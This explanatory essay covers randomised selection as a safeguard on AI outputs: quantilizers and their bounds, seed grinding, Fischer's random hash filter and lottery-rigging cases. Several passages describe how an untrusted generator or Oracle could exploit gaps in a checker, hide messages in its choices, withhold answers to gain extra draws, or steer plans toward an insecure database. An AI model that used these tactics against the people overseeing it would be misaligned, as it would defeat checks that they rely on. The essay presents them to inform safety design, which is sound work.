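# Verifiable randomness for AI selection procedures

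## Why an AI's choice might be left to chance

Verifiable randomness comes with evidence of how it was produced, so outsiders can check it instead of trusting whoever ran the draw. Some lotteries use it, as do random audits and the blockchains that pick a participant to add the next block. A few proposals for making AI systems safer would also use it: an AI system suggests many options, a checker removes the unacceptable ones, and a random draw decides which of the rest people act on.

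Suppose an AI system (the generator) proposes 1,000 plans (the candidate set) for running a regional electricity grid, and a company (the operator) runs the selection procedure. A checking program compares every plan with a written specification that sets limits on voltage, frequency and load, and all 1,000 pass. David "davidad" Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) set out a research programme, for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to build checkers of this general kind. Dalrymple's "gatekeeper" would keep an AI agent within agreed limits, and electricity grids are among the suggested early applications.

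Writing the specification is the hard part. A statement about physical safety needs a mathematical model of the grid and its surroundings, and Dalrymple wants teams of people to audit that model. They could still miss that it leaves out the wear on one old transformer, and two of the 1,000 plans might switch that transformer on and off so often that it burns out.

### Taking the best plan

Most operators would take the highest-scoring of the 1,000 acceptable plans. Here that could easily be one of the two harmful ones, because running the transformer to destruction saves money this week, and the score counts the saving but not the damage. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. *Another view of quantilizers* gives the example of a paperclip factory. Higher output usually goes along with greater value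 to the factory's owner, but a factory with an extremely high output is probably doing something the owner would hate. The problem occurs at the extreme end of the scale, which is where a search for the top score leads.

Letting the generator choose is worse if the generator has aims of its own. A harmful plan can get the top score by accident, because an omission in the score happens to favor it. A generator that has noticed the omission can exploit it deliberately, and needs to put only one harmful plan in the candidate set. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the first failure extremal Goodhart and the second adversarial Goodhart, and expects the adversarial kind to appear last, at the highest levels of optimization. The adversarial kind is also hard to catch early, since an adversary has good reason to behave well until testing ends.

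If two of 1,000 candidate plans are harmful, a uniform random draw picks a harmful one with probability 2 in 1,000, regardless of how well those two score or how strongly the generator favors them. However, the operator loses most of the benefit of ranking the plans and can expect only an average one.

Developers of language models meet a milder version of the problem in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N answers and a second model, trained to predict human ratings, picks the one it rates highest. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) compares this with a softened rule that picks one of the N answers at random, with higher-rated answers more likely to be chosen. In some cases, both in theory and in experiments, the softened rule does better because the ratings are flawed and picking the maximum exploits the flaws. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time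 Alignment* (2026) proves that another modified rule limits the same failure with little more computation than best-of-N. Both results concern accidental errors in the ratings, which are an easier problem than a generator that looks for errors.

### The quantilizer and its bound

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a compromise between choosing the top-ranked action and choosing at random. As MIRI's *New paper* describes it, a quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few per cent. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it.

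In the exact definition, γ(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, and q is a number above 0 and at most 1. The AI sorts the actions from best to worst and takes them from the top until their total base probability reaches q. It then draws one of them with odds proportional to γ. If the last action would push the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. With q = 1, this is a draw from the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a search for the best action.

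The guarantee takes two steps. The actions above the cut have total probability q, so dividing each one's probability by q makes them add up to 1. Writing Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of choosing a, this means

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all the actions:

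Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of drawing from the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows the function c that measures harm, so it covers harms that the people who wrote the specification never thought of.

In the grid example, suppose the base distribution is uniform over the 1,000 plans and each of the two harmful plans would burn out a transformer, costing £10 million. A uniform draw then has an expected cost of 2/1,000 × £10 million, or £20,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws from the top 100 plans. In the worst case, both harmful plans are among them and the expected cost is 2/100 × £10 million, or £200,000, ten times that of the uniform draw. With q = 0.01, it draws from the top ten, and the worst-case expected cost is £2 million. An operator who takes the top plan may lose the full £10 million.

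No rule with the same protection gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer. Because the protection must hold for every possible cost, including one that falls on a single action, no action a can have a probability above γ(a)/q. The expected score is highest under this cap when the top-ranked actions get as much probability as it allows, which is how a quantilizer assigns probability. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a related result for an agent that picks at random among the m states whose observed reward is at least δ. If at most k of those states have a false reward, and those k have a true reward of zero, the average true reward is still at least δ(1 − k/m).

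The bound allows up to ten times the harm expected from the base distribution γ, which is tolerable if that harm is small but may not be if it is large. This matters especially when the generator supplies the candidates, because it then helps determine γ. If it fills half the candidate set with harmful plans, a random draw picks a harmful plan half the time. Quantilizing also doesn't help when every high-scoring option is harmful, because the top tenth is then as bad as the top plan.

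*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows how the guarantee depends on the errors in the stated score. The guarantee holds if the score can overrate an action by any amount but underrate it only up to a limit. If overrating is limited but underrating is not, either plain optimization or plain imitation of the human demonstrations has a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

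Carey also tried the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the system trained to maximize that score leaned until it fell over. The maximizers gamed the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including the only one covered by the theoretical guarantee. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that limiting optimization avoids gaming, but rather weak evidence that a little optimization improves on imitation.

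Repeated choices are another weak point, which MIRI acknowledged when it announced the proposal. Two separate decisions, each with q = 1/8, can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely. If a program buys or sells one share every minute, and each action has a base probability of one half, no single trade can become more than twice as likely. But a million trades, read as ones and zeros, can spell out the code of another program, and that exact sequence can become 2^1,000,000 times as likely. If another computer happens to record the trades and run the code, the sequence can cause harm even though no individual trade does.

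### Randomness as a limit on messages

In a comment on an online forum, Dalrymple discussed a closely related worry, that an AI system behind a gate could hide messages in outputs that the gate accepts. If the specification allows exactly one answer, that answer can't carry a hidden message. If the allowed answers differ only in trivial ways, such as the order of a list, the gate can convert them to one standard form. But most real problems allow many answers that differ in substance, and any free choice among them can carry information. Choosing one plan from 1,000 can carry up to log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10. Dalrymple thought a very low limit, "maybe 2 bits per day", might be acceptable.

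Often there will be too much freedom for that, and for these cases Dalrymple suggested making the AI's behaviour random on purpose. The contained AI would set only the probabilities of different behaviours, and "a stream of certified randomness" would determine which one occurs. The AI could then send a message only by skewing the probabilities. Dalrymple hoped to bound this skew using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which would measure, in bits, how far the AI's probabilities are from a kind of average over all correct behaviours. For a sense of scale, a q-quantilizer's divergence from its base distribution is at most log₂(1/q), or about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1.

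Dalrymple wrote this in a forum comment and said he had not worked out all the details. According to another comment in the thread, one might in practice keep the leak below about a bit per sentence. Over 1,000 sentences, that still allows up to about 1,000 bits, so the guarantee would rule out smuggling a gigabyte but not a short message.

Dalrymple also left "certified randomness" undefined. In cryptography the phrase usually means random numbers with a proof, often based on quantum physics, that they are fresh. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) suggests supplying such numbers to a public randomness service, so that users would not have to trust whoever runs it. Whatever their source, the contained AI must not be able to influence the numbers, because an AI that could choose them could also choose the behaviour.

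### Seeds and the tools around them

A computer that makes a random draw needs a random value, called the seed, to start from. The rest of the draw is deterministic, so anyone who has the seed and the candidate set can repeat it and get the same result.

Drawing one plan from 1,000 takes about 10 random bits, but putting all 1,000 in random order takes about 8,530. A pseudorandom generator can supply the extra bits. This algorithm stretches a short seed into a long stream of bits that no feasible computation can distinguish from ideal random bits. Under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Recommendation for RBG Constructions* (2025), an attacker able to perform 2^w computations should be able to tell the output of a generator of strength s bits from the ideal with probability at most 1/2 + 2^(w−s−1) + ε, where ε is at most 2^−32. For s = 128 and w = 80, the middle term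 is 2^−49, so the attacker does hardly better than guessing at random.

*Getting Randomness Right* (McKay, 2026) stresses that in ordinary cryptography the seed has to stay secret, because anyone who knows it can compute the output. In a public draw, nobody should know the seed until the candidate set is final. It should then be made public so that anyone can rerun the draw.

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one letter of the input gives an output that looks unrelated, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Bonneau (2025), in *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, uses a hash function to run a lottery by hashing each player's name together with the seed and sorting the players by the results. The same method would work for choosing among plans.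 A hash can also serve as a commitment, a published value that fixes some data without revealing it.

The holder of a private key can use it to add a digital signature to a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder signed that message and that nobody has altered it since. A signature on a random value therefore proves which service issued the value, but not that the service drew it fairly.

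The quality of a seed depends on how hard it is to guess, which its length alone does not determine. The usual measure is min-entropy, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of the most likely value. Sandia National Laboratories gives the example of 128 flips of a coin that lands heads three times in four. The most likely result is all heads, with probability (3/4)^128, so the min-entropy is about 53.1 bits. Shannon entropy, which averages over all possible results, is about 104 bits. This overstates how hard the sequence is to guess, because someone trying to guess it will start with the most likely one. Hashing a weak seed does not fix it, since, as McKay puts it, conditioning "CANNOT increase entropy". For example, a 256-bit hash of today's date looks random, but anyone can compute it.

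### Four properties of a random source

*SoK* (Raikwar and Gligoroski, 2022), a survey of protocols by which several parties produce shared random values, lists four properties that a source of such values should have. The source is unpredictable if nobody can guess the value better than chance before a stated time, and unbiasable if nobody can make some values more likely than others. It is publicly verifiable if anyone can check afterwards that the value came from the stated rule, and available if nobody can stop the value from appearing on time.

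Many sources of randomness have one of these properties but lack another. If the operator rolls dice in a locked room, the result is unpredictable, but outsiders have to trust the operator's report of it. Bonneau raises the same objection to central services such as random.org. If three people announce numbers in turn and add them up, anyone can verify the total, but the third person has heard the first two numbers and can choose one that gives whatever total they like. A hash of the date is always available, but anyone can compute it in advance.

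In the RandRunner protocol, participants take turns leading, and each has a secret shortcut through a slow computation. According to Choi (2025), in *Distributed Randomness in Adversarial Settings*, even the strongest attacker cannot bias its output once it is running. But a leader can compute the next value early and withhold it while everyone else computes it the slow way.

The properties also depend on one another. Someone who can bias a value can, to that extent, predict it. For example, a person who can discard every even result knows that the number will be odd. Someone who can see a result and then block it, forcing a new draw, can bias the outcome.

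Bias also needs a careful definition. Raikwar and Gligoroski's test checks the output one bit at a time, so it would miss an attacker who forces the first two bits to match, since each bit alone is still 0 half the time. Choi's test compares the whole output of a run that includes the attacker with that of an honest run. It also covers bias that only the attacker could detect, using a secret key.

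The grid operator's 1/q bound assumes that the draw follows the stated probabilities. A generator that can predict the seed can put a harmful plan in the winning position. An operator who can try many seeds in private and keep a favourite, a practice known as grinding, can get a harmful plan chosen without changing the order. The chance of a burnt-out transformer may then be close to 1, rather than 2 in 1,000 or even 2 in 100.

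## How choosing the seed restores optimization

*Taming Iterative Grinding Attacks on Blockchain Beacons* (Gaži, Quader and Russell, 2025) defines grinding as resampling a random value several times and picking the most desirable outcome. The paper studies blockchains, where the value decides who adds the next blocks. Grinding is possible because whoever picks the seed can see the result of the draw before anyone else does. In a draw among AI-generated plans, that person can choose the plan while appearing to leave it to chance.

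Whoever chooses the seed might be the operator, an employee with access to the server, or the generator itself if it runs on the machine that picks the seed. Changing the inputs that determine a seed works as well as changing the seed directly. If the seed is the hash of a document, for example, moving a comma gives a new seed. The Cardano blockchain's developer page *hash grinding* warns that an attacker can win a supposedly fair raffle this way.

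### The chance of finding a harmful option

Let p be the probability that a single draw picks a harmful option. The draw misses with probability 1 − p. Different seeds, put through a good hash function, give results that behave like independent draws, so k seeds all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them gives a harmful option is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

This is at most kp, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The bound is close to the true value when kp is small and uninformative once kp exceeds 1.

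With one harmful plan among 1,000, p is 0.001:

| Seeds tried (k) | Chance of finding the harmful plan | Upper bound kp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 100% |
| 6,905 | 99.9% | none |

The last row comes from solving 0.999^k = 0.001, which gives k = ln 0.001 / ln 0.999, or about 6,904.3. Someone who stops at the first success needs 1,000 tries on average.

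*NeuCoin* (2015), the design paper for a cryptocurrency, applies the same formula to an attacker who holds 10% of the coins and has all the computing power of the Bitcoin network. It puts the odds of success at about 1 in 10^87, because each try has almost no chance of succeeding under its model. A draw from a short list lacks this protection, because if even one of 1,000 equally likely plans is harmful, p is at least 1 in 1,000.

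### Bits of influence

A party that can choose among k seeds, each giving an independent draw, has log₂ k bits of influence. One seed gives none, two give one bit, and a thousand give about 10. A message hidden in the choice can carry at most that many bits, so Dalrymple's tentative limit of 2 bits per day would allow a choice among four draws a day.

Grinding weakens the guarantee of the quantilizer, which draws at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution γ. Its probability Q(a) of choosing action a is at most γ(a)/q. Now suppose someone runs it with k seeds and keeps whichever result they like. They can end up with a only if a came up at least once, and the chance of that is at most k·Q(a). Writing Qₖ(a) for the probability that they end up with a,

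Qₖ(a) ≤ k·Q(a) ≤ (k/q)·γ(a).

Multiplying by the cost c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Qₖ(a)c(a) ≤ (k/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The factor 1/q becomes k/q, however the party chooses among its k results. In the grid example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws from the top 100 of 1,000 plans. If someone can try 100 seeds, the guarantee is no better than that of a quantilizer with q = 0.001, which always takes the top plan.

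If both harmful plans are in the top 100, an honest draw has an expected cost of £200,000. Someone looking for a harmful plan has an 18.3% chance of finding one after trying ten seeds, for an expected cost of £1.83 million. After 100 seeds, the chance is 86.7% and the expected cost is £8.67 million.

Grinding is best-of-N sampling with the grinder's private preferences as the score. On average, the best of k draws falls at about the top 1/(k + 1) of the distribution as the grinder ranks it. The operator gave up the highest-scoring plan to avoid this kind of search, and grinding brings the search back for someone who may know exactly what the checker missed.

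### How long the search takes

One core of an ordinary computer can compute at least a million SHA-256 hashes of short inputs per second. At one hash per draw, 6,905 draws take about seven milliseconds. If each draw hashes each of the 1,000 plans with the seed and sorts the results, as in Bonneau's lottery, the search needs 6.9 million hashes, which take about seven seconds. Even if only one option in a billion were harmful, searching long enough for a 99.9% chance of finding one would take a little under two hours at one hash per draw.

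Hashing takes little compute, but judging each result may take a lot. If the seed picks from a fixed list of plans, the grinder only has to work out once which plans are attractive, then try seeds until one selects an attractive plan. If the seed drives the word-by-word sampling of a language model, the grinder has to run the model again for every try.

Cardano's *Ouroboros Randomness Generation Sub-Protocol* estimates the cost of attacking a system in use. An attacker who controls the last x opportunities to add a block before the random value is final can add or withhold each block, and so choose among up to 2^x values (x bits of influence). The estimated cost is about $56 for x = 20 and $3.1 billion for x = 50. The most thorough version of the attack costs about two million times as much as the simplest, mainly because the attacker examines the consequences of each value in more detail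 and over a longer period.

The procedure's designers can also make each try slow. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026) models an attacker who must put every candidate seed through a slow computation before a deadline. On one computer, G seeds take G times as long as one, so the attacker may run out of time. With G computers, the attacker can try them all at once, so the delay may not stop an attacker who can afford that much hardware.

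### Why the seed shows no trace

Rerunning the draw confirms that the plan follows from the published seed, but not that the seed was the first one the operator tried.

Examining the seed doesn't reveal grinding either. Of the 2^256 possible 256-bit seeds, about one in 1,000, or roughly 2^246, lead to any given plan. A grinder who wants that plan ends up with a random one of these seeds. The seed therefore has about 246 bits of min-entropy and looks just like an honest one, even though the outcome of the draw was certain in advance.

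More generally, if someone chooses among k random values of n bits each, no value is chosen with probability above k/2^n, so the min-entropy of the choice is at least n − log₂ k. Gaži and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for the harder case where each random value feeds into the next, so an attacker's influence can build up. They conclude that Ouroboros Praos, Cardano's protocol, is secure against attackers with up to about 12% of the stake (the coins that count towards selection), regardless of the attackers' computing power.

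The outcome can reveal grinding, but usually too late. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the operator is grinding for the one harmful plan, and then that plan wins. An honest draw would pick it 0.1% of the time and a determined grinder 99.9% of the time, so the engineer should now put the chance of grinding at about 91%. But this inference requires knowing that the plan is harmful, and if anyone had known that before the draw, the checker could have rejected it.

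### Predicting the seed and discarding a draw

Someone who can predict the seed doesn't need to change it to rig the draw. A generator that can compute the winning position before it submits its list can put the harmful plan there on the first attempt, even if the seed is perfectly random. If the draw sorts plans by a hash of their text and the seed, position doesn't matter, but the generator can reword the harmful plan until its hash comes first. With 1,000 plans, this typically takes about a thousand rewordings. Fixing the candidate set before anyone can know the seed prevents both attacks, but it doesn't stop an operator from then trying seeds in private.

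A person can also influence the selection after a draw by discarding the result. If they can cancel a finished draw, perhaps by claiming that the server crashed, they get a second one. With d cancellations they choose among up to d + 1 draws and have at most log₂(d + 1) bits of influence. One cancellation raises a 0.1% chance of drawing a candidate they want to just under 0.2%. If half the candidates would suit them, it raises their chance from 50% to 75%.

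If everyone knows when a draw is due, cancelling it leaves evidence, because the result is missing or late. Grinding leaves none, because the attacker tries many combinations of inputs in private before publishing anything. *SoK: Distributed Randomness Beacons* (Choi, Manoj and Bonneau, 2023) includes this privacy in its definition of a grinding attack and lists withholding a message as a different attack. An operator would struggle to explain 6,904 cancelled draws as server crashes, but can try 6,905 seeds in private without having to explain any of them.

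### Fischer's random filter

In an online forum post, Simon Fischer proposed a safeguard that uses randomness to filter answers from what Fischer calls an Oracle, a powerful but untrustworthy AI system that searches for an answer meeting a stated goal. Let S be the set of answers that are good enough, and let D be the set of dangerous answers in S, which also serve some aim of the Oracle's. The operator picks a random hash function h that maps every possible answer to a whole number from 0 to m − 1, and accepts only answers in S that h maps to 0.

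Each dangerous answer maps to zero with probability 1/m, so the chance that at least one gets through is at most the sum of these probabilities, |D|/m, where |D| is the number of answers in D. About |S|/m good answers also get through, and Fischer proves that the chance of none doing so is less than m/|S|. The operator therefore wants an m far above |D| and far below |S|. For example, suppose there are 10^12 good answers, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and m is 10^7. The chance that any dangerous answer gets through is then at most 1 in 10,000. About 100,000 good answers remain, and the chance that none do is below 1 in 100,000.

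The filter works by reducing the Oracle's influence from about 40 bits, a choice among 10^12 answers, to about 17 bits, a choice among about 100,000 answers selected by chance. Substituting k = |S|/m and p = |D|/|S| into the grinding bound kp gives |D|/m again.

All this assumes that nobody chose h. If someone can try k hash functions, each has a chance of at most |D|/m of letting a dangerous answer through, and the chance that at least one of them does is at most

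k|D|/m.

In the example, this bound reaches 1 at 10,000 hash functions. Someone who knows the 1,000 dangerous answers can test that many functions with 10 million hashes, which takes about ten seconds.

Some hash functions make cheating easier still. Fischer notes that the filter doesn't need a cryptographic hash, because the proof only requires the hash values of any two answers to be uniform and independent. A simple function such as h(x) = ax + b, calculated modulo a prime m, meets this condition for answers x from 0 to m − 1 if a and b are random, and a similar formula handles longer answers. But anyone who can set b can choose b = −ax and let through any answer x they like, without a search. Deriving a and b from a seed with a cryptographic hash would force a cheat back to trial and error.

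The Oracle might also gain extra draws by refusing to answer. If the operator responds to each refusal with a new hash function, the Oracle can keep refusing until one lets a dangerous answer through. Fischer saw a similar danger in loosening the filter after a refusal, since an Oracle could hold back a good answer until m was low enough for a dangerous one to pass. Fischer suggested comparing several Oracles and replacing any caught withholding answers. This would fail if they all followed the same deceptive strategy.

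One commenter objected that even one bit of influence could be too much. In their example, people ask an Oracle for a plan to cure cancer, and the plan needs a database. Two common products would do equally well, but one has an insecure default password. The Oracle uses its single bit to pick the insecure one every time, the system leaks onto the internet, and no reviewer sees anything suspicious in the plan.

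Another commenter replied that the Oracle in this story has far more than one bit. If the filter leaves two answers, the Oracle can choose between two complete plans that chance has selected, but not which detail of a plan to change. Fischer agreed, and said that measuring optimization in bits is subtler than it first appears.

The reply's arithmetic is correct, since one bit at most doubles the chance of any outcome. If half of all acceptable plans use the insecure database, someone who can choose between two random plans can get an insecure one 75% of the time, and near-certainty takes about ten plans, or 3.3 bits. But the objection still has force, because an honest draw would then pick an insecure plan half the time. Fischer's filter depends on dangerous answers being rare, and the commenter's main point was that insecure plans are common even when nobody is trying to produce them.

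### Attacks on randomness in machine learning

AI developers use random numbers to shuffle training data, set a model's starting weights and add protective noise, and attackers can interfere with all of these. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) describes an attack on randomised smoothing, a method for certifying that small changes to an image will not change a classifier's answer. The method adds normally distributed noise to the image thousands of times and counts the classifier's answers. It uses the counts to calculate the certified radius, which is the size of change the answer should withstand. If an attacker inflates this radius, an answer that a small change could alter will appear safe.

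The researchers used 500 images from a standard test set, with 10,000 noisy copies of each for the certification. Their first attack replaced the normal distribution with others. Uniform noise inflated the radius by at least half for 35% of the images they compared, but the classifier kept only 128 of its 374 correct answers. A subtler attack altered the random number generator in NumPy, a widely used software library. One bit in each 64-bit output decides whether the noise is positive or negative. Making the noise always positive inflated the radius by up to 81 times, and by at least half for 28% of the images.

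That strongest version is easy to detect, but the weaker ones are harder. Three of the 15 tests in NIST's standard suite detected every altered generator in streams of a million bits. However, two of the weaker versions became detectable only in streams of more than 100,000 bits, and NIST's recommended minimum for those three tests is 100 bits. One of the two also passed a common test for normally distributed data on 5,000 samples, while still inflating one image's radius sixfold.

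These attacks leave statistical traces because they change the distribution of the random numbers. Grinding discards some of the output of a generator that works properly, so no test of the generator will reveal it.

*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveys how the main machine-learning libraries produce random numbers and finds several with predictable seeds. Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default. TensorFlow Privacy, which adds noise to protect the people whose data trained a model, takes the seed for some of that noise from the computer's clock. The paper describes how a participant in a shared training project could exploit this. If the participant can narrow the server's start time to a ten-second window, a clock that counts microseconds leaves only 10 million possible seeds, or about 23 bits. The participant can try them all offline, reconstruct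 the noise and subtract it. This is an attack by prediction, because the search only finds a seed that the server has already used.

The proposed remedy, RNGGuard, scans a library's source code for functions that use random numbers. It replaces insecure calls with secure ones while a program runs, and it can also test the numbers statistically. The replacements lengthened one round of ordinary training from 15 to 22 seconds, and the statistical tests lengthened it to 132. For training with privacy noise, checking only every tenth sequence, in parallel, cut the time from 571 seconds to 108, compared with 55 without protection.

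In a trial attack, the researchers made the function that sets a model's starting weights draw from the wrong distribution. RNGGuard detected the change and restored the correct distribution. But this change was crude. RNGGuard tests only 100 numbers at a time, so it would probably miss the weaker alterations that Dahiya and colleagues tried. It is designed to protect developers from careless defaults and tampered software, and it can't stop a developer who runs the same program with many good seeds and keeps the result they prefer.

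## Looking random and being fair: lotteries and draft drawings

People call a draw random in at least three senses. Its output may pass statistical tests, which look for patterns such as one digit coming up too often. It may be fair, in that every entry has its stated chance. Or it may be secure, in that no insider can control or predict the result. A draw can have one of these properties without the others. The RAND Corporation published a book of a million random digits. The digits pass the usual tests, but anyone with a copy can look up the next one. In a 1955 review of the book, the statistician John Tukey suggested that several parties each name a number and use the sum to choose the starting page.

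### The 1969 draft lottery

On 1 December 1969, US officials drew capsules containing birth dates from a glass bowl to decide the order in which they would call young men for military service. The first date drawn got number 1 and the last got 366. *Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) describes how two officers loaded the capsules. They put the January capsules in a box and pushed them to one side with a cardboard divider. Then they poured the February capsules into the empty side and pushed them in among the January ones, and so on through the year. The January capsules went through this mixing 11 times and the December capsules only once. One officer shook the box several times and carried it up three flights of stairs. Before the draw, someone poured the capsules into the bowl. Nobody stirred them, and the people drawing mostly took capsules from the top.

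In a fair draw, each month's average number should be close to 183.5. Johnson, Dawes and Conley (2019), in *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?*, give the actual averages:

| Month | Average | Month | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 201.2 | July | 181.5 |
| February | 203.0 | August | 173.5 |
| March | 225.8 | September | 157.3 |
| April | 203.7 | October | 182.5 |
| May | 208.0 | November | 148.7 |
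| June | 195.7 | December | 121.5 |

Every month in the first half of the year is above 183.5 and every month in the second half is below it, so men born late in the year tended to be called sooner. By mid-December, according to The Harvard Crimson (1969), MIT students had spotted the pattern, and the estimate of its probability was about 1 in 500. (There are 924 ways to choose which six months have the lowest averages, and two of them split the year in half, which gives 1 in 462.)

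That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the students chose the pattern after seeing the numbers. Someone who looks for 100 unrelated patterns, each with a 1 in 500 chance, has an 18% chance of finding at least one. *Nonrandom Risk* (Starr, 1997) reports a correlation of −0.226 between birth date and draw number, which is harder to dismiss. For a random order of 366 dates, the correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√365, or about 0.052, so the observed value is 4.3 standard deviations from zero. Chance produces a correlation that far from zero about once in 60,000 draws. Even someone who tried 100 patterns would find one that extreme only about once in 600 draws.

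Nobody seems to have intended this. The officer who poured out the capsules didn't know which end of the box he had poured from, and pouring from the other end might have favoured men born late in the year instead. The draw was unfair even though no insider controlled it. It also repeated a mistake from the 1940 draft lottery, when officials emptied 9,000 capsules into a bowl from boxes of about 100, roughly in numerical order, and stirred them with a small paddle. Fienberg reports that no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws.

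The 1969 results stood, but the Selective Service redesigned the next drawing, held in July 1970, with advice from Tukey. The National Bureau of Standards supplied 25 randomly ordered lists of dates and 25 of numbers. Officials picked one of each to set the order for loading capsules into two clear plastic cylinders, one for dates and one for numbers. They turned the cylinders for an hour before the draw and several more times between selections. Starr compares the two lotteries by counting the dates from each half of the year that got a number in the lower half of the range. In 1969, 74 were from the first half of the year and 109 from the second. In 1970 the split was 94 to 88, which is well within what chance would produce.

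Using two independent steps also protects against a fault in one of them. In Tukey's example, two people each toss a coin, and the result depends on whether the coins match. If one coin has two heads and the other is fair, they still match half the time. More generally, if the coins land heads with probabilities 1/2 + a and 1/2 + b, they match with probability 1/2 + 2ab. Two coins that each land heads 60% of the time match 52% of the time. The protection works only if neither person can see the other's coin before choosing how their own will land.

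A trial run would probably have revealed the poor mixing in the 1969 draft lottery. Tukey suggested testing the mixing with black and white capsules, and the Selective Service tested the new cylinders this way. In 1969, the officers could have loaded white capsules for January to June and black ones for July to December, then checked whether the colours stayed apart after mixing.

### The Pennsylvania lottery of 1980

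On 24 April 1980, Pennsylvania's Daily Number came up 666. The game used three machines, one for each digit, in which a jet of air blew numbered ping-pong balls up a tube. The Hustle's *The local TV star who rigged the lottery* describes how Nick Perry, the television announcer for the draw, arranged with a lottery official to swap the balls for replicas. A colleague had injected white latex paint into all the replicas except the 4s and 6s, and the extra weight kept the painted balls from rising.

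This left eight possible results instead of 1,000 and cut the min-entropy from about 10 bits to at most 3. The group didn't need to know which of the eight would win, because betting $1 on each cost $8 and the winning ticket paid $500.

The lottery had precautions against this. An independent laboratory regularly checked that the official balls differed in mass by no more than 1.75 milligrams, but it never saw the replicas. The storage room needed two keys, but according to TribLIVE's *666 an infamous mark of state lottery fix in 1980*, Perry had one and his accomplice had the other. A practice draw usually took place at 6:30 p.m., but that evening the woman who would have run it stayed in a waiting room until 6:55.

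The group's betting led to the scheme's discovery. The group had also bet with illegal bookmakers, who used the state's number for their own games. The Christian Science Monitor's *Most state lotteries are clean, but some corruption is seeping in* reports that the bookmakers refused to pay, which set off an official investigation. A bar owner then told investigators about customers who had bought hundreds of tickets on combinations of 4 and 6. One of them had phoned the announcer's booth from the bar.

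The size of the payout was much less informative. Butler Eagle's *Lottery scandal brought down beloved TV personality* reports that the lottery paid out 338% of the money bet that day because many people like to bet on triple numbers. It had paid out 312% when 888 came up the year before. A bookmaker claimed that someone had rigged that draw too, but the indictments covered only 666.

A few practice draws with the balls about to be used on air would have caught the fraud. With fair balls, the probability that all three digits are 4s or 6s is 0.2³, or 0.8%, and the probability of two such results in a row is about 1 in 16,000. By 2010, the state ran 12 test draws before each evening drawing and three after it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lottery Nothing fishy about 7 7 7 7* (2010). The later tests are useful because someone could swap the balls after the earlier ones.

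### Eddie Tipton and Hot Lotto

Testing lottery equipment before and after a draw is reliable only if the equipment works the same way during the draw. Eddie Tipton, a security director at the Multi-State Lottery Association, wrote software that made lottery machines work differently during some draws than during tests. The association built random number generators for several US states, including three that Wisconsin used for its Megabucks game. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) explains what investigators found in them.

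One file in the software checked three conditions before each draw:

- the date was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year;
- the time was after 8 p.m.;
- the day was a Wednesday or a Saturday.

If any condition failed, the program produced random numbers normally. If all three held, the file calculated two seeds from facts Tipton knew, such as the machine's name and how many numbers the game drew, and used them to calculate the winning numbers. Four of the roughly 314 Megabucks draws between December 2007 and December 2010 met the conditions.

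In 2007 Tipton gave a friend, Robert Rhodes, several index cards with sets of numbers to play. Rhodes won a $2 million jackpot with one of the sets. Tipton may have needed several because he couldn't be sure which machine the lottery would use.

The winning numbers that day were 7, 10, 35, 38, 45 and 49, which look ordinary. Players who knew nothing about the code probably still had about the stated 1 in 13,983,816 chance of matching all six, although anyone who matched them would have had to share the jackpot with Rhodes. The draw could therefore look random and give ordinary players about the stated odds, even though an insider knew roughly what the result would be.

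Statistical testing was unlikely to find this. Averaged over many years, the date and weekday conditions both hold on about one day in 430, and on any other day a test would be examining a generator that worked properly. Even on the right evening, looking at one set of numbers would not be enough.

Certification failed for a different reason. An outside body checked the code before the machines went into use, but the file on Wisconsin's machines was not the one the association had submitted. *Hacking Lottery Machines* (Schneier, 2016) points to a report that the change came after a security audit. Rhodes told investigators that Tipton had compiled the code on camera while an auditor watched online, and had substituted an altered file with the same size and checksum. A checksum is a short value for detecting accidental changes to a file, and simple kinds are easy to match on purpose. Tipton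 would have had no practical way to match a SHA-256 hash. An outsider could have hashed the certified file and the file on each machine's disk and compared the two. This would need to be done on a separate computer, because altered software on the machine could report whatever hash the auditor expected.

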